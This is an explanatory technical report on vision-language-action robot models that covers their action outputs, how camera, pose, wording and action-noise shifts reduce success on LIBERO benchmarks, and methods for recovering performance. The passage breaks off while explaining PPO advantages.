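# How vision-language-action robot models lose and regain performance when conditions change

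## How VLA models control a robot, and what online adaptation means

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Given a picture of a kitchen counter, the current angles of the arm's joints and the sentence "put the bowl on the plate", it produces numbers that specify where the arm should go and when the gripper should close. Roboticists use the word "policy" for any rule that picks a robot's next actions from what it observes, so a VLA model is a policy. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control.

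Those recordings come from particular rooms, cameras and arms. When the lighting changes or a motor weakens, the robot often fails at tasks it used to complete. A frozen policy, one whose weights stay fixed during use, tends to repeat the same mistake while the new conditions last. Online adaptation means trying to recover the lost performance while the robot is operating, by using experience from the new conditions to change the policy or the commands sent to the robot.

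Robots used language and vision networks some years before VLA models existed. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first phase to 2018–2021, when these networks handled perception and a separate hand-built controller decided the motion. In March 2023, Google's PaLM-E could generate commands in English, which a second, smaller model translated into movements. Four months later, Google's RT-2 output the movements directly as numbers, without a second model, and Google introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for this kind of network, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *OpenVLA* (2024) then presented an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Several members of the RT-2 team left to found Physical Intelligence, which released its VLA model π0 in 2024. Figure, Unitree and Nvidia also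 use VLA models, according to the blog Construction Physics.

### One control cycle

In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the network receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. From these it predicts the next 50 actions together, called an action chunk. At 50 actions per second, the robot carries out the first 25 in half a second. It then replans, which means it discards the remaining 25 and predicts a new chunk from fresh images. Arms that run at 20 actions per second replan after 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds. Each prediction takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, with 27 milliseconds spent generating the actions and the rest processing the images and instruction.

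Models predict actions in chunks because large networks are slow. According to Understanding AI, the smallest version of RT-2 produced about five actions per second, when a robot should ideally get about 50, so its motion was jerky. *OpenVLA* reports about six per second for its model, which predicts one action at a time.

While a robot executes a chunk of actions, the model receives no new images. If a lamp goes out just after π0 replans, the robot continues with the actions already planned, and the network may not receive an image of the darkened scene for up to half a second. Researchers choose how many actions to execute before replanning, and the number can vary even for the same model. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a 450-million-parameter model that replans after every action in simulation but only after all 50 actions in a chunk on physical robots. At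 30 actions per second, the rate in the paper's timing analysis, that is about 1.7 seconds without a new image. Less frequent replanning also gives adaptation methods that correct the policy at each replan fewer chances to do so.

The unused actions at the end of a chunk are worth keeping. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* that these actions cover the same period as the beginning of the next chunk. If a chunk has six actions and the robot executes three, actions four to six of the old chunk and one to three of the new one are two plans for the same moments, made from an older and a newer image. The two plans stay close together while conditions are steady, but in the paper's example the gap between them jumps at the first replan after a disturbance.

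### Action tokens and flow matching

VLA models produce actions in two ways, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the discrete and the continuous route. A model's route determines which adaptation methods it can use.

OpenVLA represents actions as discrete tokens. At each step it receives the current image, with no memory of earlier ones, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. It outputs seven numbers, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as movement along x, y and z, rotation in roll, pitch and yaw, and the state of the gripper. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, a language model that outputs tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary, so the designers had to convert the numbers into tokens. For each of the seven dimensions, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles keeps a few outliers from widening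 the bins. If sideways movement ranged from −2 to +2 centimetres per step (an invented figure), each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The designers then replaced the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with the bin numbers.

OpenVLA generates an action one token at a time, as a language model generates a sentence, and at each position it assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins. Many adaptation methods adjust those probabilities. An algorithm can make a movement's seven tokens more likely in the same situation if the movement turned out well, and less likely if it turned out badly.

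π0, SmolVLA and NVIDIA's model in *GR00T N1* (2025) take the continuous route and have no bins. They use flow matching, which starts from a chunk of random numbers and pushes it, step by step, towards a usable plan. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and an equally large block of random noise ε and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the robot's observation, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. (The π0 and GR00T N1 papers both print this difference the other way round, which would run their own update rule backwards.) In use there is no demonstration, so the model starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction v in small steps of size δ:

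A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · v(A^τ, observation)

π0 and SmolVLA take ten such steps to produce 50 actions, and GR00T N1 takes four to produce 16. All actions of the chunk emerge together, and each can have any value.

Flow matching does not readily provide the probabilities of the actions it generates, so a training algorithm cannot directly raise the probability of a good action. A flow-matching model can instead be given a better action chunk as a target, and the ordinary training procedure moves its output towards that target. Lee and colleagues observe that several earlier adaptation methods assume discrete tokens, or a component that predicts future images, and do not carry over directly to flow-based models. A good result on OpenVLA, which generates discrete tokens, is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help π0, which uses flow matching. Variants of the same model can also differ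 in their output type, since π0-FAST generates tokens and OpenVLA-OFT can output continuous values.

### What shifts, and when

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions at deployment and those in the training data. A shift can enter at different points in the control cycle, and it helps to identify where.

A change in conditions may affect the camera images, through darkness, blur, sensor noise or an unfamiliar tabletop. It may also affect the instruction, when a familiar task is described in unfamiliar words. Objects may be in new places, or extra ones may be in the way; the images are then clear, but the task requires a movement that the demonstrations never contained. The robot's body may also respond differently to commands, because a motor has worn out or the gripper holds something heavy. In this last case, the network's plan can be entirely right and the arm can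 still fall short. The error arises after the network has produced its commands, so only later images or joint angles can reveal it.

Papers categorize their tests differently, so their labels need careful reading. *ROAD-VLA* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests seven simulated environments under the headings visual, compositional and execution robustness. The two execution environments change the starting geometry and move things partway through the attempt, so this report counts them as layout shifts rather than changes in how the robot's body responds to commands. None of the seven involves a weakened motor or a reworded instruction.

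The onset of a shift is when it begins. Among Wang and colleagues' environments, only the repositioning one has a disturbance that begins mid-attempt. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, every disturbance begins mid-attempt, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a normal run. When the onset is late, the robot can use a plan it made from a good image moments earlier as a reference. A shift present from the first image leaves no such reference, but if it persists, the robot may get many attempts to learn about it.

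### Four responses

One response is to prepare the policy before deployment, by training it on disturbed images or adding a component that makes its vision less sensitive to disturbance. Some methods instead clean up the image before it reaches an unchanged policy. This also counts as preparation, because nothing learns from experience during deployment. Preparation probably helps most with disturbances that someone anticipated.

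A second approach is to fine-tune the model on new demonstrations, which people record under the new conditions. *OpenVLA* showed that this is feasible on consumer graphics cards with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Shukor and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of their physical tasks. That effort is reasonable for a permanent change, such as a new type of arm, but fine-tuning on new demonstrations can't help when conditions change in the middle of a task, such as when the lights fail.

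The robot can also learn from reward in the new setting. After each attempt at the task, it receives a score for whether it succeeded. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then makes the actions from better-than-expected attempts more likely, while limiting the size of each change. Wang and colleagues use this type of method. Nobody has to demonstrate the task in the new conditions, but the robot needs many attempts, and each one has to be judged. A simulator can do both with little effort. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to check whether the cup is on the shelf and return it to its starting position for the next attempt.

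Test-time adaptation without reward updates the policy during deployment with no expert labels and usually no true reward, so it needs a substitute signal. Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including a learned estimate of task progress and a comparison between the future images a model predicted and those the camera then recorded. They themselves use the leftover part of the previous action chunk. Any substitute can be wrong, and *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update changes the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether the update was good. A badly adapted arm may knock over a glass and change the scene in every later image, whereas a badly adapted image classifier only mislabels the next picture. *VANE* therefore checks each candidate update against the observations that follow and applies it to the live policy only if they support it.

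The boundaries are not sharp. *Juno* (2026) describes "test-time training" in which a physical arm first makes 40 attempts in each new condition. The model then adapts offline and runs without further updates. Success rose from 40% to 65% under image noise and from 55% to 70% under changing light. These gains are large and required no new demonstrations, but the model learns only between attempts, so the method cannot correct a failure in progress. The same procedure also raised average success in simulation from 68.5% to 72.7% when conditions had not changed, so some of the apparent recovery may be general improvement that was possible without a shift.

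### Measuring loss and recovery

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Wang and colleagues add the degradation margin, which is a policy's success rate in the training conditions minus the same policy's success rate under the shift. To find out how much of a loss an adaptation method repaired, one needs a third quantity, the share of lost success regained:

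(adapted success under shift − frozen success under shift) / (frozen nominal success − frozen success under shift)

Nominal conditions are those the policy was trained for, without added disturbance. In an invented example, a frozen policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts under nominal conditions and in 50 of 100 when the camera image is blurred. This drop of 30 percentage points is its degradation margin. With adaptation, the policy succeeds in 62 of 100 blurred attempts, so it regains 12 of the 30 lost points, or 40%.

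Now suppose that the same adaptation has damaged the policy's ordinary skill, so that it succeeds in only 70 of 100 attempts with a clear image. The adapted policy's margin is then 70 − 62 = 8 points, down from 30 before adaptation. Ten points of that apparent 22-point improvement come from the policy getting worse at the original task. The share regained is still 40%, because its formula doesn't include the adapted policy's success rate under nominal conditions. Either measure can therefore mislead if it is reported without the success rates used to calculate it.

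### LIBERO, and what a simulated success is worth

Most of these measurements come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated table-top tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: the objects' positions, the objects themselves, or the goal. In the spatial suite, for example, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, and it must choose between two identical bowls by their position. The remaining 100 tasks mix these variations, and ten of them are long tasks called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The simulator checks for success automatically, using a set of conditions for each goal such as "A is on B" or "the drawer is open", and the attempt ends when all of them hold.

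Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning, meaning how a robot learns new tasks without forgetting old ones. Later researchers added disturbances such as blur, fog and weak motors. LIBERO is useful for adaptation studies because researchers can control the test conditions. They can start the frozen and adapted policies from identical scenes, apply the same disturbance at the same moment, and repeat this hundreds of times without a human judge. A difference between the two success rates is then good evidence that the adaptation method had an effect, at least in that simulation.

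It is much weaker evidence about how often a physical robot would succeed. Simulated contact and friction are approximations. A simulator can also pause while a network computes, whereas a cup keeps sliding while a physical arm waits for an update to finish. And the policy may run differently on the physical robot, as SmolVLA's two replanning schedules show.

Shukor and colleagues report results from both simulation and a physical robot. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, SmolVLA and π0 score almost the same, at 87.3% and 86.0%. On three tasks with a low-cost physical arm, SmolVLA averages 78.3% and π0 61.7%. The gaps are much wider on individual tasks. π0 leads by 100% to 75% at picking up a cube and placing it in a box, while SmolVLA leads by 90% to 40% at stacking. The near-tie did not carry over to the physical arm, but the tasks and the arm differ from LIBERO's, so the comparison does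 not test how well simulation predicts reality. The scoring also differs. In simulation an attempt counts only if the robot finishes the task, while on the physical arm grasping the cube already earns half a point, so a "success rate" of 75% need not mean that three in four attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues list the lack of physical trials among the limits of their own study. Lee and colleagues did test a physical arm, including with the room lights switched off.

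## How far frozen models fall

On LIBERO's ordinary tasks, many VLA models now succeed in more than 90% of attempts. A frozen policy's degradation margin is how much of that success it loses when conditions change, and adaptation can recover at most that amount.

### Seven disturbances in one simulator

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available models on LIBERO tasks, changing one kind of condition at a time. The table shows the drop in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over all ten models and for three of them individually. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

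| Disturbance | What changes | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, moves 15–75° around the scene, or turns by 2–10° | 62.1 | 37.4 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joints start at unusual angles | 60.1 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.7 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass | 39.8 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
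| Object layout | Extra objects appear, or the target object has moved | 29.7 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 29.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the sentence | 25.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| Background | New textures on walls, floor or table | 23.1 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

These averages are weighted towards one design, because four of the ten models are OpenVLA-OFT or close relatives of it. Even so, changes to the camera and the starting pose lower performance much more than the other changes do. π0 completes 94.2% of tasks under nominal conditions but only 6.6% when the arm starts in an unusual pose, even though the objects are in their usual places. A likely reason is that the demonstrations begin from much the same pose, so the model never had to learn to reach the object from anywhere else.

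Models' losses under the camera disturbance vary partly because some models have a second camera. Fei and colleagues moved only the fixed camera that views the scene from outside, so a model with another camera on the robot's wrist still receives one familiar picture. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points with its wrist camera and 78.5 in a version without one. When the team replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts using the wrist view alone. Success fell to almost zero when both views were black. A small drop under changed lighting may therefore mean only that the close-up wrist image changed very little. A wrist camera does not guarantee a small loss, since π0 also receives more than one image and still lost 78.4 points when the fixed camera moved.

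The layout score combines a small effect and a large one. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected π0, π0-FAST and three other models, but putting the target object in a new place sharply reduced their success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have partly memorized where the target usually is. That fits the starting-pose result, since in both cases the robot needs a path that the demonstrations did not contain.

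Disturbances in a real room often occur together, and the losses then tend to be larger than the separate results suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of 2,000 attempts with a moved camera and in 39.1% with an unusual starting pose. If each problem reduced successes by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, about 23% of attempts would succeed with both, but the measured rate was 19.1%. For layout changes combined with sensor noise, the same calculation predicts 53%, and the measured rate was 44.6%. Using a slightly different formula, Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of 15 pairs of disturbances.

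### How LIBERO-Plus sets severity

LIBERO-Plus has physical strength settings for blur and fog. For example, the width of the Gaussian blur rises from 1 to 10 over five steps. Its overall difficulty levels instead depend on how well models performed. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA on each of the 10,030 test cases. A case is level 1 if all four models solved it and level 5 if none did.

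By this definition the four models score 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5, so a graph of their success by level is not very informative about them, though it is more informative about other models. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a bigger disturbance. A 20° camera shift that hides a drawer handle could be at level 5, and a 60° shift at level 2.

The selection of test cases seems to have had little effect on the measured losses. It could also have exaggerated them, because the team generated 14,000 cases and discarded those that all or nearly all models solved. But π0 scores 15.8% with a moved camera in the initial analysis and 13.8% on the final benchmark, and under changed light its score rises from 79.6% to 85.0%.

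The supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* also describes a small test with a physical arm that picks up cookies. Its success rate was 66.7% in the original setting and between 26.7% and 46.7% under six kinds of disturbance. Each score at a given severity level is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five attempts per level and fifteen per disturbance. If so, the results for a moved camera (26.7%) and sensor noise (33.3%) differ by a single attempt. The losses are therefore not an artefact of the simulator, but fifteen attempts per disturbance are too few to rank the disturbances by how much they reduce performance.

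Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its average success under disturbance rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with an unusual starting pose. The training runs included new camera angles, 5° away from those in the test, but no new starting poses.

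### Do the models use the instruction?

Rewriting the instruction reduced the ten models' performance relatively little, and Fei and colleagues doubted that good language understanding was the reason. The rewrites can be drastic. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" asks the robot to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the stove, which it also describes in a roundabout way. A model that still succeeds either understands language very well or does not use the instruction.

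To test whether the models use their instructions, Fei and colleagues gave them an empty one. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object suite, in which the robot puts groceries into a basket. When the researchers instead named a different item from the same scene, success fell almost to zero across the models. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, the original target in that scene. The researchers infer that the models tend to ignore instructions completely and map a familiar picture to a familiar movement.

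The detailed scores show that it is too strong to say the models ignore instructions completely. In the object suite, a model can infer the task from the picture, because a particular arrangement of groceries goes with a particular target. In the goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know whether to open the drawer or turn on the stove. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scores 99.0% on the object suite and 53.2% on the goal suite, π0 scores 70.0% and 39.3%, and UniVLA scores 86.9% and 45.6%. The goal suite is not simply harder, since OpenVLA-OFT still scores 93.9% there when the lighting changes. The models seem to use the instruction, though poorly, when the picture doesn't determine the task.

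One finding doesn't fit this account. Fei and colleagues report that an empty instruction significantly lowers OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the suite of long tasks. Performance should also drop on the goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and it's hard to see how the robot could choose the right one without an instruction.

### One changed word

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, October 2026) found much larger effects from much smaller edits. It tested π0.5, the successor to π0, on LIBERO tasks with 50 attempts per phrase. The model succeeded in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". The word "plate" may have drawn the arm towards a dinner plate, but success rates are not enough to confirm this. Plainer wording did not always work better, as "fire up the stove" succeeded in 100% of attempts and "turn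 on the stove" in 6%.

They also tested π0 in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of physical robot set-ups, using a version that π0's developers had already fine-tuned on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. Calling a plate a "dish" still lowered its score by 19 points (and π0.5's by 56). Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised its score by 44 points. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no single rule about colours would help on both.

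Watts and Cui searched for extreme pairs, so these examples don't show how much a typical rewording lowers performance. They also tested 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 21 significant differences, too few to explain the main result. Among tasks from the model's fine-tuning set, 44% of pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points. Among other tasks only 5% did, which is roughly what chance would give. A gap of 98 points with 50 attempts per phrase is also too large to be due to chance.

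The same split appears when the instructions are deliberately convoluted. On tasks from the fine-tuning set, π0.5 fell from 97% to 47%. On the remaining tasks it scored 52% with the standard instruction and 48% with the convoluted one, a difference too small to be meaningful. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. Their findings are therefore closer to those of Fei and colleagues than they appear from the headline numbers, because a model can ignore the instruction in one scene and depend on its exact wording in another.

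A failure caused by wording is also weak evidence that the robot can't perform the movement. For each SIMPLER task, Watts and Cui searched for the phrase that worked best. With standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with unfamiliar nouns than on tasks with familiar ones. The best phrases shrank that gap to 3 points, so the policy could already perform most of the movements when given the right words.

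Before deployment, a language model analyzed the scores of 5,453 combinations of task and phrase and wrote 10 to 20 rules for phrasing instructions, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". At deployment, another model rewrites the user's instruction once, before the robot moves, and the policy's weights do not change. On twelve new tasks, π0's success rate rose by 16 to 27% relative to its earlier rate, depending on how people or models had phrased the original instruction.

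### Noise in the commands

All the disturbances so far affect the policy's inputs or the arm's starting position. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also disturbs the policy's output. Of its 17 perturbations on LIBERO, six affect the camera image, three affect the instruction, and three change the environment through an external force, irrelevant objects or different lighting. The other five alter the action after the network has chosen it, by adding uniform or Gaussian noise, applying a constant bias, flipping values at random or inserting sudden spikes. The paper uses these five to represent sensorimotor noise, worn actuators and unexpected knocks.

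The researchers expressed each disturbance as a percentage of the largest allowable value for its type so that they could compare different types. On this scale, noise in the actions reduced performance the most. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at 2.5% action noise, and it failed every attempt at 5%. It tolerated disturbed inputs much better, and noise in its observations reduced performance only at high levels.

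Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to how VLA models learn. A model trained on fixed demonstrations has mostly seen the states that a competent human operator passes through. One wrong movement puts the arm in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the model's next prediction is worse and moves the arm further off course. In theory, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length. A robot that practises in its environment also learns how to get back on course, so its error grows only in proportion to the length. This is a good reason to expect action noise to hurt performance, but the experiment measured only the drop in performance and did not test its cause.

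Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, a method that finds distracting regions in the camera image and paints over them before the policy receives it. It raised π0's success rate by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 with Gaussian image noise, but by only 4.0 on average across the visual disturbances. The gain was 0.0 for all other types of disturbance. They conclude that visual robustness does not carry over to other inputs. This result is nearly inevitable for BYOVLA, because painting over part of an image cannot correct a disturbed motor command. Training the policy itself on disturbed images would test the claim more fairly.

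### Training against the worst case

RobustVLA, the method that gives the paper its name, fine-tunes a policy before deployment. One part of it prepares π0 for disturbed actions. As explained earlier, flow matching mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε to give A^τ, and trains the network v to predict the direction A − ε from the mixture and the observation o. The ordinary loss is

‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

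RobustVLA adds a small disturbance δ to the demonstrated actions. The chunk becomes A + δ, the mixture becomes A^τ + τδ, and the correct direction becomes A + δ − ε. The algorithm searches for the δ, within a fixed size limit, that makes the network's prediction worst:

max over δ of ‖v(A^τ + τδ, o) − (A + δ − ε)‖²

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus this worst-case loss, multiplied by a weight. The ordinary loss keeps the policy close to the demonstrations, and the added term penalizes abrupt changes in the policy's output when an action is slightly off. (Guo and colleagues print the direction with the opposite sign, but the idea is the same.)

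The search uses training loss as a proxy for task success because the demonstrations contain no failed attempts. In a pilot study, the two had a correlation of −0.95. However, the training does not capture the consequences of a disturbed action. It pairs the disturbed action with the original image, whereas disturbing a real robot's action would also change the next image.

A second part of the training penalizes the network for changing its action when a disturbance, such as a blurred picture or a reworded instruction, leaves the task unchanged. To choose among the many possible disturbances, the algorithm uses a multi-armed bandit method, which favours those that have done the most harm so far but still tries those it has rarely used.

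RobustVLA improved success by an average of 12.6 points across the 17 perturbations when built on π0, a flow-based model, and by 10.4 points when built on OpenVLA, a token-based model. Under mixed disturbances, the gain was also 10.4 points. Because the method adds no external model, it ran 50.6 times as fast as BYOVLA. The algorithm selects its training disturbances from a known list, so the result mainly supports the method for disturbances that somebody expected.

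Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned both models for a physical FR5 arm and tested them under four types of disturbance. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's with 25 demonstrations and 30 points higher with 100. The first gap implies that π0 succeeded in at most 34.4% of attempts, so it may partly reflect how badly π0 learns from so few examples. The second gap is more informative about robustness because π0's performance had levelled off by 100 demonstrations.

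### The moved camera

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that moving the camera makes a robot misjudge where things are, rather than lose its ability to act. They divide a VLA model into two parts. The visual encoder, which turns an image into a list of numerical features, does the "spatial modelling". Everything after it does the "physical modelling", which combines those features with the instruction and produces the actions. A new viewpoint changes the picture but not the task, so they expect the encoder's features to be misaligned while the rest of the model still works.

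Their test is to repair only the visual part and see whether performance returns. They used π0.5 and gave it one human demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint. The simpler of their two methods, Feature Token Modulation (FTM), leaves every existing weight unchanged. It rescales and shifts the features that come out of the encoder:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

F holds the features for all patches of the image, with 2,048 numbers per patch. The vectors γ and β also have 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ multiplies each number in a patch by the corresponding entry in the vector. For example, if the new viewpoint raised the seventh feature by 0.3 in every patch, setting the seventh entry of β to −0.3 would cancel the change. The same γ and β apply to every patch and every task, so the method has only 4,096 trainable parameters.

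Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA) reaches further into the encoder. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, on the encoder's linear layers. A layer with weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are the small added matrices, B tall and narrow and A short and wide. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, but with the paper's usual width of 16, B and A have only 32,000 between them. Over the whole encoder this comes to 4.7 million parameters. Applying LoRA to the entire policy takes 467 million.

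| π0.5 with a new viewpoint | Trainable parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 48.5% |
| FTM | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| LoRA on the whole policy | 467 million | 90.3% |

Watts and Cui measured a success rate of about 97% for π0.5 from the usual viewpoint on ten LIBERO tasks. If that is the baseline, FTM regains about 80% of the lost success and FLA about 87%, which are large shares for so few parameters. Most of the remaining gap is in the long tasks, where FTM reaches 70.0% and FLA 77.5%.

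Li and colleagues also tested changes in light, texture and image noise. The frozen policy already scored 96.2%, 96.0% and 93.5% on these, so there was hardly any loss to repair and the tests add almost nothing to the argument. Li and colleagues report an average of 90.5% for FTM over the four disturbances, but its four individual scores average 93.2%.

Both methods fine-tune the model on new demonstrations, so they suit a permanent change in camera position. They need only one demonstration per task, whereas Shukor and colleagues collected 50.

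### Does the repair prove the diagnosis?

The experiment supports one half of the diagnosis well. The part of the network that produces actions stays frozen during FTM and afterwards succeeds in 87.1% of attempts, so it must have kept most of the skill it needs. The best evidence in the paper is that FTM learns only 4,096 numbers, shared by all patches and tasks, which could not plausibly store a new set of movements for forty tasks.

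The success of FTM and FLA does not show that the fault lies in the visual encoder, because a small change in the part that produces actions might also compensate for the new viewpoint. Ruling this out would require freezing the encoder and training a similar number of parameters elsewhere. Li and colleagues compare FTM and FLA with LoRA on the whole policy, with learned prompts and with models that have a different visual encoder, but none of these comparisons isolates the action part. The learned prompts do provide some evidence that extra parameters don't help everywhere. They add 131,000 parameters outside the encoder and score 75.1% over the four disturbances, below the 83.6% of the policy with no adaptation.

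The demonstrations create a second ambiguity, because the robot received an example of each task from the new viewpoint and was then tested on the same tasks. If the repair corrects a general misalignment between the camera and the rest of the network, it should also work on tasks without a new example. Training on half the tasks and testing on the other half would check this easily.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, but it assumes what it is meant to support. Its premises are that performance declines solely because the visual features drift, and that similar features lead to similar actions, so that the change in behaviour is at most a constant times the drift. They then derive that a correction restores the original behaviour if it brings the features close to a reference point, the average feature vector over all training images. But a correction could satisfy the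 theorem by replacing every image's features with that average, leaving the robot unable to tell one scene from another. The proof shows that small corrections can keep the actions near a reference, but not that they restore a useful policy.

A plot of the features before and after FLA gives more direct evidence. Before adaptation, features from the new viewpoint form a cluster far from the original features, and afterwards the two clusters lie side by side. However, the plot uses t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve the distances between clusters, so the plot is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it.

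Li and colleagues also tested FLA on a physical Franka Panda arm. After adaptation with a single example from a new viewpoint, the arm stacked blocks, opened a drawer, pressed a button, picked up a block and closed a microwave door. They report "consistent success" on all five tasks, but give no success rates and no count of the frozen policy's successes. The test therefore shows that FLA is feasible on a physical arm, but the size of the recovery is unknown.

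### Which input is the weakest?

Fei and colleagues report that models are most vulnerable to changes in the camera and the starting pose, while Guo and colleagues report that they are most vulnerable to disturbed actions. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different sets of changes. LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues' benchmark, doesn't disturb the robot's actions. Guo and colleagues didn't test new starting poses, and their closest test to moving the camera was rotating or shifting the image, which keeps the same view of the objects.

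Severity probably accounts for much of the rest. Disturbances set to the same percentage of their maximum aren't equally hard. Noise of 5% in an image changes a pixel by about 13 brightness levels out of 256, and the network can average over thousands of pixels, whereas an action has only seven numbers and nothing to average over. A constant bias in the action also accumulates. An offset of 5% of full speed, left uncorrected for 100 steps, moves the arm as far as five steps at full speed. A reworded instruction has no obvious maximum. The finding that actions are the most fragile therefore partly reflects the choice of scale. It also concerns noise and sudden errors more than lasting physical changes such as a hidden load, which RoboAda's tests address.

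LIBERO-Plus has a similar problem. It moves the camera by up to 75° around a table, which is a drastic change even though the abstract calls the perturbations "modest", and nobody has established that it matches a given change of wallpaper. Li and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT, already fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, with small, medium and large camera shifts, and its success rate was 88.1%, 65.5% and 42.1% respectively. That 46-point spread is wider than the 39 points between the most and least harmful kinds of disturbance in Fei and colleagues' averages. With smaller shifts, camera movement could have ranked among the least harmful kinds.

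The studies disagree about which model is more robust, and their choice of disturbances can explain this, though severity doesn't. Guo and colleagues found π0 more robust than π0-FAST by 5.1 points and recommend building on π0, but on LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST leads by 61.6% to 53.6%. π0-FAST copes far better with a moved camera and somewhat better with a new starting pose, and Guo and colleagues tested neither. Across the other five disturbances in Fei and colleagues' initial LIBERO-Plus analysis, π0 averages 73.8% and π0-FAST 70.0%. That 3.8-point lead is close to the one Guo and colleagues measured.

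Wording is harder to rank among the disturbances because Watts and Cui report the worst cases they could find, while Fei and colleagues report averages. Rewording an instruction can be one of the less harmful disturbances on average, even if changing a single noun can make a reliable robot fail almost every time. The worst case may matter more than the average to someone who gives a robot a single instruction.

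An unusual starting pose is the strongest candidate for a weakness that all these models share. Moving the camera lowered scores by 19 to 91 points depending on the model, but an unusual starting pose lowered them by at least 44.9 points for all ten models. It is also the disturbance that Fei and colleagues' extra training, which included no new poses, left largely uncorrected.

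## Learning from task reward in simulation: ROAD-VLA and PPO

A robot may cope better with unusual starting poses if it practises the task and learns from a score for each attempt. This method, called reinforcement learning (RL), is easiest to run in simulation.

### One score for 560 choices

Wang and colleagues tested their method, ROAD-VLA, on simulated tasks in which the robot has 80 steps to pick up an object and put it on a plate. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per step, so one attempt involves 560 token choices. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This reward doesn't identify which choices caused a failure. The arm may have approached the object perfectly for 30 steps and then closed the gripper slightly too early. Making all 560 tokens less likely would also discourage the good approach. Such errors cancel out over many attempts, because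 good approaches also occur in successful ones, but needing many attempts makes learning slow.

PPO, the algorithm introduced earlier, spreads the credit more precisely with a critic. This is an extra output of the network that estimates, from the current image, how much reward the robot will still collect. Call the estimate V(s). Suppose it is 0.50 just before the gripper closes and 0.80 once the gripper holds the object. With later rewards discounted by γ = 0.99 per step, the grasp was worth 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.29 more than the critic expected. The grasp therefore earns credit long before the attempt ends. An action's advantage adds up these surprises from the current step onwards:

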